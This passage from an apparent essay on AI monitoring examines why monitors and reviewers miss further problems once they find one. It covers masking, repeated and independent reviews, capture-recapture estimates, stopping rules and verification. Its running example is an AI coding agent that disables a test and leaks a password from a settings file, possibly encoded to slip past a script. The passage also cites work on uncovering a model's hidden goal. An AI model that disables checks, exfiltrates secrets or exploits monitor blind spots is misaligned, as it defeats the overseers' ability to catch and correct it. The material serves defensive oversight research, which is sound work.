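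The researchers used the usual formula, which probably exaggerates the 10-point loss measured when the display was repeated immediately. The benefit of the delay may also have little to do with memory. After half a second, people tend to resume their search, but after several other displays they probably start over, which gives them another full chance to find the pale T. Either way, airport practice resembles the delayed version, because screeners remove the suspicious item and X-ray the bag again.

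The counterpart for an AI monitor is to repair or mask the first problem and send the material to a fresh call. In code, a developer can fix the bug and have the new version reviewed. In a log, a program can replace the disabled test with an ordinary test run of the same length. Adding a note such as "already reported, ignore this" resembles the change of colour that helped people, but the finding stays in the monitor's text and could still influence the search.

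Nobody seems to have measured how well masking a known problem works with AI monitors, but the matched cases suggest what to expect. Masking the disabled test turns a log with both problems into one with only the leak. Suppose recall for the leak is 45% with the test present and 60% without it, and that misses on different passes are independent. An ordinary pass followed by a masked one would find the leak 78% of the time (1 − 0.55 × 0.40), compared with 70% for two ordinary passes (1 − 0.55 × 0.55). Most of the improvement over a single pass comes from looking twice, and masking adds 8 points. Masking adds nothing if the first finding doesn't lower recall.

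Masking can also destroy evidence, for example when the disabled test was a clue to the leak. A repair can introduce a new bug, and a masked log can become inconsistent if later steps refer to the masked event. The reviewer should keep the original and check every new finding against it.

### Continuing past a failed proof

Some software stops at the first problem by design. Rocq, a proof assistant that checks mathematical proofs line by line, halts at the first error. If a proof treats several cases in separate branches, an error in one branch hides any errors in the next. In *RAIN*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) built an agent that writes proofs for Rocq and gets around this limitation.

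When Rocq reports an error, RAIN records it, comments out the rest of the failed branch, and inserts a command that makes Rocq accept the branch without proof. Rocq then continues and may report an error in another branch. RAIN collects up to two more errors this way and gives them all to the language model together. It discards messages that may result from the skipping itself, such as one saying that the proof is incomplete. The final proof must still pass with nothing skipped.

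Collecting several errors reduced cost by 7.0% and time by 10.9% on theorems that both versions could prove, but it did not raise the success rate, which was 90.9% with this feature and 91.4% without it. The similar success rates are understandable, because Rocq accepts a proof only when it has no errors, so the agent would have seen the later errors anyway after repairing the earlier ones. In an audit, no program will reject the report if the monitor misses the password leak, so finding later problems on the first round could be worth more there than it was in RAIN.

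### Using the first finding as a lead

A first finding can also help when other problems are likely to be of the same kind. Programmers often repeat a mistake, and fixing it in one place leaves the copies in the code. *One Bug, Hundreds Behind* (Wu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) presents BugStone, which starts from one repaired bug. A language model turns the repair into a rule, an ordinary program lists every place in the code where the rule applies, and the model checks each place separately.

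In one example, the repair added a missing check to a command that sets up a queue for background work. The command can fail when memory runs short, and code that continues anyway may crash. The program listed 197 uses of the command in the Linux kernel. The model flagged ten of them, and people confirmed four as violations, three of which were the same kind of bug as the original.

BugStone started from 135 repaired bugs and flagged 22,568 possible violations in the kernel. Wu and colleagues examined 400 of them by hand and confirmed 246, a precision of about 62%, compared with 92% on a test set made from known bugs. Nobody knows how many real violations BugStone missed in the kernel.

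BugStone uses the first finding only to decide which places to list for checking. The program then presents every place where the bug could recur, so the model can't check only the most obvious copies. The same method would suit the payments log. Once a monitor has reported the disabled test, a program can list every command that changed a test file or skipped a test, and new model calls can judge each one.

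None of those calls would find the password, because it has nothing to do with tests. Similarly, players in the luggage game found a second item most easily when it was identical to the first. A search for repeats should therefore run in addition to the general review, with its own budget, so that following a productive lead doesn't use up the calls needed for the rest of the log.

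## Using independent reviewers and deciding when to stop

A model that mistakes the password leak for routine traffic may do so whether it reads the log whole, in pieces, or with the disabled test masked. A second reviewer might not make the same mistake. But every extra reviewer costs money and raises more false alarms, so whoever runs the audit also has to decide when to stop adding them.

### What further reviewers add

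When Anthropic pooled the findings of many investigator agents, the success rate at identifying a model's hidden goal rose from 13% to 42%. The agents worked separately, so a wrong hunch in one investigation didn't spread to the others.

If each attempt independently succeeds 13% of the time, at least one of four will succeed 43% of the time (1 − 0.87⁴), and at least one of ten 75% of the time. So if the pool had many more than four agents, either the agents tended to fail together or combining their findings sometimes left out a correct answer. Anthropic also developed and tested its agents on the same task, so the success rates may not carry over to other models.

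A reviewer given a broader question can catch what a report on a narrow question left out. In the radiology cases where a request about a lung nodule led models to omit an emergency, Shin gave each narrow report and the original description of the scan to a second model, and asked it to flag any critical finding the report had omitted. GPT-4o mini alone mentioned the emergency in none of 24 cases, but with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the critic, the pair reported it in all 24. On 24 matched cases with no emergency, the critic raised three false alerts but never invented an emergency. In one, it disputed how the report had classified the nodule, and in the other two, it complained that the report didn't say something was normal or stable.

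This is a good result for one extra call per report, but the emergencies were easy to recognise. The models in Shin's main experiment reported nearly all of them when asked an open question. The critic therefore made up for the narrow scope of the original task, and the experiment doesn't show whether a critic would notice a leak that looks like ordinary network traffic.

Stone (2026), in *A Single LLM Is an Incomplete Code Reviewer*, examined harder material from two months of one software team's code reviews. Two to four models reviewed each piece of work independently, and a person then reconciled their reports. The 18 pieces contained 154 confirmed defects, of which 87 (56.5%) were each reported by only one model. No model found more than about 64% of the defects in the code it reviewed.

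Stone's answer keys consist almost entirely of what the models found, so they leave out any defect that all the models missed, and real recall was probably lower. A Claude model also drafted the answer keys, and Claude models were among the reviewers. All the code came from one team, which limits how far the percentages apply elsewhere.

No model reviewed the same code twice, so the study can't show whether a different model adds more than a second run of the same one. Suppose two runs of one model each find 60% of the defects and miss the rest independently at random. Both runs will find the same 36% of the defects, and exactly one run will find another 48%, so 57% of the defects found (48/84) will come from only one run. With three runs, that share is 31%, and both shares are higher if each run finds fewer defects. Chance alone could therefore produce much of Stone's 56.5%.

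Stone also reports that one provider's models found 33.6% of the defects on average, two providers' models 57.1% and three providers' 74.6%. These figures exaggerate the benefit of a second provider, because a defect counts as missed even if the provider never reviewed the code that contained it. Google's Gemini, for example, is scored as finding 6 of the 154 defects, although the code it reviewed contained only 39 of them.

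### Why repetition can disappoint

Suppose a monitor finds, on average, half of the problems in a log on each pass. If every problem has a 50% chance of being found each time, three passes will miss 12.5% of them (0.5³). If half of the problems have a 90% chance and the other half have a 10% chance, the average is the same, but three passes will miss 36.5% (the average of 0.1³ and 0.9³).

| Passes | Missed if every problem has a 50% chance | Missed if half have 90% and half have 10% |
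|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 41% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 36.5% |
| 5 | 3% | 30% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 17% |

After two passes over the mixture, almost everything left is hard to find, and each further pass finds only a tenth of what remains. Real audits look more like the mixture. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) had a model repeatedly review 110 faulty Python functions that had passed their visible tests but failed hidden ones. One review flagged 10.7% on average, and eight reviews together flagged 30.0%. If each function had had the same 10.7% chance of being flagged in every review, eight reviews would have flagged about 60%.

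Adding other models helped find faulty functions but also increased false alarms. Twenty readings by models from three families flagged 48.2% of the faulty functions, but they also flagged 36.0% of the correct ones, compared with 16.0% for the eight readings by one model. Forty readings by models from six families still missed 32 of the 110 faulty functions.

Some of these defects may be impossible to find by reading. Dong had two models examine the 57 faulty functions that the first three families had all missed. Both models concluded that for 44 of the functions, the written task didn't specify what the hidden test expected. A reviewer can't spot a breach of an unwritten rule, so if the coding agent's instructions don't list the outside servers it may contact, a clearer rule will help the monitor more than another pass. When Dong added one sentence telling the auditor to look for what the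 visible tests didn't cover, the auditor flagged 25 of 56 faulty functions in a single reading, up from 10.

Repeating a review can also add mostly doubtful reports. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) compares five identical runs of each of several model configurations with the findings of Snyk's own code scanner. When a configuration found one of the scanner's flaws, it found it in all five runs in 134 of 158 cases. Of the models' 161 other reports, 80 appeared in only one run and 22 appeared in all five. Some of the inconsistent reports may be real flaws that the scanner missed, but someone has to check them.

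A second look also works badly when the reviewer's earlier work is still in its context. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) tested reviews of 30 documents and programs with about five known errors each. When a model reviewed its work once in the session that produced it, 26.2% of its findings were correct and it found 28.3% of the errors. With a second review in that session, those figures were 21.0% and 22.7%. (The single-review figures leave out one of three runs, and including it would narrow the gap.) A review in a fresh session found 27.1% of the errors, about as many as the single review in the original session, with fewer false alarms (31.5% of its findings were correct).

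#### Reviewers that work differently

An ordinary program and a language model make different mistakes. In another of Dong's experiments, a program that checked data against its documentation flagged 92 of 140 faulty items, and an AI auditor flagged 65. Together they flagged 112, close to the 114 expected if their misses were unrelated.

The two complemented each other even more clearly on scientific reports. A program that traced every number to its source flagged all 49 reports in which the numbers didn't match. It flagged none of the 25 reports in which someone had entered the same wrong result everywhere, but the AI auditor flagged 23 of them.

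For the payments log, a short script could search every outgoing request for the passwords stored in the settings file. It would run the same search even if a monitor had already found a disabled test. The script would miss a password that the agent had encoded before sending, but a model might catch it.

### Estimating what nobody found

Two independent reviews can also help estimate how many problems both missed. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back and catch another batch. If half of the marked fish turn up in the second batch, that batch probably contains about half of all the fish in the lake.

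Suppose one reviewer finds 12 problems in a log, another finds 10, and 6 of these are the same. The second reviewer found 6 of the first reviewer's 12, which suggests a recall of 50%. If 10 problems are half of the total, the log contains 20. The two reviewers have found 16 different problems between them (12 + 10 − 6), so about 4 remain unseen. In general, the estimated total is

*n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

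where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers that the two reviewers found and *m* is the number that both found.

The estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. It would be 17 if the reviewers had shared seven findings instead of six, and 24 if they had shared five.

The more serious difficulty is that reviewers tend to find the same easy problems and miss the same hard ones. Suppose there are 100 problems, and each pass has a 90% chance of finding each of the 50 easy ones and a 10% chance of finding each of the 50 hard ones. Two passes will each find about 50 problems, with 41 in common, so the formula estimates a total of 61 (50 × 50 / 41). Together the passes have found 59 different problems, so the tester would conclude that only two remain, when 41 do.

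Capture-recapture does much better when the reviewers' misses are unrelated. Dong's program and AI auditor found 45 of the same faulty items, which gives an estimated total of 133 (92 × 65 / 45), compared with a true total of 140. Two passes of one model are a poor basis for the estimate, but pairing a model with an ordinary program may work well.

False alarms instead make the estimate too high, because reviewers seldom share them. If three of the first reviewer's 12 findings and two of the second's 10 were false and unshared, the corrected estimate would be 12 (9 × 8 / 6) instead of 20. The estimate is also too high if the tester doesn't notice that two differently worded findings describe the same problem. The tester should therefore confirm the findings and merge duplicates before calculating the estimate.

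#### The record in software inspection

Software engineers have used capture-recapture since the 1990s to decide whether to inspect a document again. According to *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections*, no version was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, and the estimates were substantially too low. *A comprehensive evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating software defect content* (2000) recommends a version that allows for some defects being harder to find than others, calculated with the jackknife.

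The simplest jackknife uses the number of problems that only one reviewer found. A high number suggests that many problems remain unfound. With *k* reviewers, the method multiplies this number by (*k* − 1)/*k* and adds the result to the number of different problems found. In the example with 100 problems, four passes would find about 67, with 15 of them found by only one pass. The jackknife estimate is 78 (67 + 15 × ¾), which is better than 61 but still well short of 100.

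An estimate from repeated runs also covers only the flaws that reviewer can recognise. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) reports ten identical scans of the same code with GPT-5 mini. Each scan produced between 125 and 147 findings, and together they produced 243 different ones, of which 56 appeared in every scan and 55 in only one. The jackknife estimate of how many the scanner would eventually report is about 290, though some of these would be false alarms. Four runs of one model are a weak substitute for the four inspectors in the older research, because those inspectors had different habits and experience.

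### Four ways to decide when to stop

| Stopping rule | What it ensures | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed budget, such as three passes | The cost is predictable. | The review ends at the same point however many problems remain. |
| A completed coverage log | Every part or category has a verdict. | The reviewer can examine the right part and misjudge it. |
| No new findings in *k* passes | More passes of the same kind would probably add little. | Hard problems can stay hidden, and new false alarms can keep the review going. |
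| An estimated remainder below a limit | The tester has a number to compare with the risk. | The number is too low if the reviewers share blind spots. |

A fixed budget is reasonable when a company has many logs and little is at stake in each. Earlier results can help set it. In the ten identical scans, a second scan added 32 new findings on average, a third added 18, and a tenth would have added five or six. Three scans recovered 76% of all the findings, and five recovered 86%. A company that knows what a scan costs and how many findings turn out to be real can work out when another scan is no longer worth the money.

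#### Stopping when the evidence is complete

A coverage log, which records what the reviewer has examined, can also show that an agent has stopped too soon. *HALT* (Roh and Han, 2026) tested a similar idea on agents that answer questions by combining several facts. Before the search begins, the system lists the facts the answer requires. After each search, a small model checks the evidence collected so far against every item on the list. The search is complete only when the evidence supports all of them.

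An agent using a 7-billion-parameter model stopped before that point on 51%, 64% and 79% of the questions in three test sets. In the first set, HotpotQA, Roh and Han made the agent keep searching on the 511 questions where it had stopped early, and the share of exactly correct answers rose from 16.2% to 32.3%. The gain was 26 percentage points on questions where further searching completed the list, and only 3 points where it didn't. Running all of these searches to the limit of eight rounds gave almost the same accuracy, 31.1%, so the list's main advantage was saving searches.

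The experiments also show why finding one relevant thing is a poor reason to stop. With a smaller agent, the first search found enough to support at least one required fact on 77% of HotpotQA questions, but most of these questions need two. A monitor that stops once it has found the disabled test is similarly treating one relevant finding as enough.

Roh and Han tested small models on question answering, where the question implies which facts are needed. In an audit, nobody can list a log's unknown problems in advance, but the tester can still list what the monitor must establish, such as where each secret went and why each test changed. The lists don't have to be perfect. In Roh and Han's tests, lists that a model generated from the question alone gave a gain of 7.1 points across all HotpotQA questions, compared with 8.2 points for lists based on the benchmark's annotations.

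#### Stopping when nothing new turns up

*Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an audit of eight files in which a model found problems, someone fixed them, and the model checked everything again. The model found nothing in the ninth round, and the author stopped there because another full round would have been expensive, but recommends that others wait for two clean rounds in a row.

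Two passes that find nothing are good evidence against problems that are easy to detect, but weak evidence against hard ones. If a problem has a 50% chance of detection on each pass, two passes will both miss it 25% of the time. If the chance is 10%, both will miss it 81% of the time, and it would take 29 passes to bring that below 5%.

A related method is to track the running total of problems found and stop when the curve flattens. *Crowdtesting* (2018) applies it to software tests in which many people submit bug reports. In the example with 100 problems, the first pass finds 50, the second adds nine and the third adds four or five. The curve bends sharply after the first pass, when half of the problems are still undiscovered.

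Whichever version the tester uses, only *confirmed* new findings should count. Otherwise the review will never end if the model raises a different false alarm on every pass.

#### Stopping below an estimated limit

A tester could stop when the estimated number of unseen problems falls below one, as long as the estimate comes from reviewers with different weaknesses. Even then, it is safer to treat the estimate as a minimum. As a separate check, the tester could plant a few known problems and count how many the reviewers find.

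Developers who review many sessions can instead limit the chance that the *next* session will show a kind of failure they haven't yet seen. The Good-Turing estimate of that chance is the share of reviewed sessions with a kind of failure that has appeared only once. If 5 of 500 sessions each show a kind of failure found in no other session, the estimate is 1%.

A developer who recalculates this after every session and stops as soon as the number looks low enough will sometimes stop during a lucky streak. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) provides an upper limit that avoids this problem. The limit holds at every point in the test at once with a chosen probability, such as 95%, so the developer can check it after each session and stop whenever it is low enough.

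The sessions must resemble those in actual use, or differ from them in a known way. The developer also needs a reliable way to recognise failures. Li and colleagues extend the method to cheap automated judges, but it still requires correct labels for some sessions. If a monitor reports only the disabled test in every session that also has a leak, the leaks will never be counted, and the limit will fall even though they continue.

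### When the reviewer also makes repairs

Many coding tools let a model look for bugs, fix them and look again until it finds none. This is the "no new findings" rule with repairs between passes, and it can damage correct code. *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It* (Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon, 2026) tested such loops on C++ programs written for programming competitions, using hidden tests to check whether each version worked. The models saw only the current program, not the tests or earlier changes.

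When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made one bug fix at a time to programs that started out correct, each round broke a working version 29% of the time and repaired a broken one only 6% of the time. For programs that started out faulty, the repair rate was 2%. The model did better when it rewrote the whole file, repairing 10% of broken versions of the initially faulty programs and breaking 7% of working ones.

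Some loops never ended. In one, the model decided that a calculation needed an extra "+ 1" and then, in the next round, that the "+ 1" was a mistake. Without a record of its earlier changes, it could go back and forth forever. Other loops ended because the model proposed an edit to a line that wasn't in the program, so the end of a loop isn't evidence that the code is correct.

The experiment used only Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen2.5-7B, both weak by current standards. Most real projects also have tests that would catch some of the damage. Still, the experiment is a good reason to finish the search before starting repairs. A developer can then test each repair separately and undo any that fail.

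### False alarms and a separate verification stage

The simplest way to get more findings from one reviewer is to tell it that it may have missed some. *CR-Bench* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 174 code changes, each with one known bug. One version of the reviewer read the change once, while the other went back over its review with instructions to look for missed bugs and refine its comments. A judging model then sorted the comments into those that identified the known bug, other valid suggestions, and noise.

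GPT-5.2's recall rose from 27.0% to 32.8%, while the number of useful comments for each useless one fell from 5.11 to 1.95. For GPT-5 mini, recall rose from 18.4% to 27.6% and the ratio fell from 2.89 to 0.91, so most of its comments were noise. The published percentages imply roughly these counts:

| Reviewer | Known bugs found | Useless comments |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one reading | 47 | 220 |
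| GPT-5.2, told to look for missed bugs | 57 | 380 |
| GPT-5 mini, one reading | 32 | 230 |
| GPT-5 mini, told to look for missed bugs | 48 | 790 |

For each additional bug it found, GPT-5.2 also made about 16 useless comments, and GPT-5 mini made about 35. A developer might accept that for code that handles payments, but probably not for every small change. Some of the "other valid suggestions" may also have been real bugs missing from the answer key, in which case the second look helped more than the table shows.

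Asking the reviewer to be more selective would reduce false alarms, but it would also lose some of the extra bugs. An alternative is to use separate prompts for finding and verifying problems. The finder reports anything suspicious, and a verifier then tries to confirm or refute each report. Suppose a log contains ten problems, and the finder reports eight of them along with 32 false alarms. If the verifier keeps 90% of the real problems and rejects 90% of the false alarms, about seven real problems and three false alarms will remain. Precision rises from 20% to 69%, and recall falls from 80% to 72%.

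*Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) used verification of this kind in a month-long search for flaws in widely used software. Some agents argued that a suspected flaw was real while others tried to disprove it, and some of them saw only the claim, not the reasoning behind it. A model from a different family then reviewed the candidates that survived. The process rejected about 79% of some 171 candidates. The search led to three publicly catalogued vulnerabilities, a fourth still under embargo, and several accepted fixes.

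In an early campaign, more than 80 agents agreed that the encryption library OpenSSL had a flaw that didn't exist. They had all made the same wrong assumption about how the library handles a badly formed message. Another agent disproved the claim by compiling the library and running three test cases. Agarwal then required a practical test wherever one was possible.

The verifiers also unanimously rejected a real flaw in lcms2, a colour-management library, because triggering it seemed to require a 174-megabyte file. An agent assigned to find another route then triggered it with 4.8 kilobytes. Agarwal didn't measure recall, so we don't know how many other real flaws the process discarded.

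Agreement between models is therefore weak evidence for or against a finding, and verification should rely on something a program can check. For the payments log, the verifier could compare the text the agent sent to the outside server with the password in the settings file, and a match would confirm the leak.

Rejected findings are worth keeping because the tester can use them to estimate how many real problems the verifier rejects. If a person checks a random 50 of 500 rejected findings and two are real, the full set probably contains about 20 real problems. Running the finder again won't recover them if the verifier keeps rejecting them.
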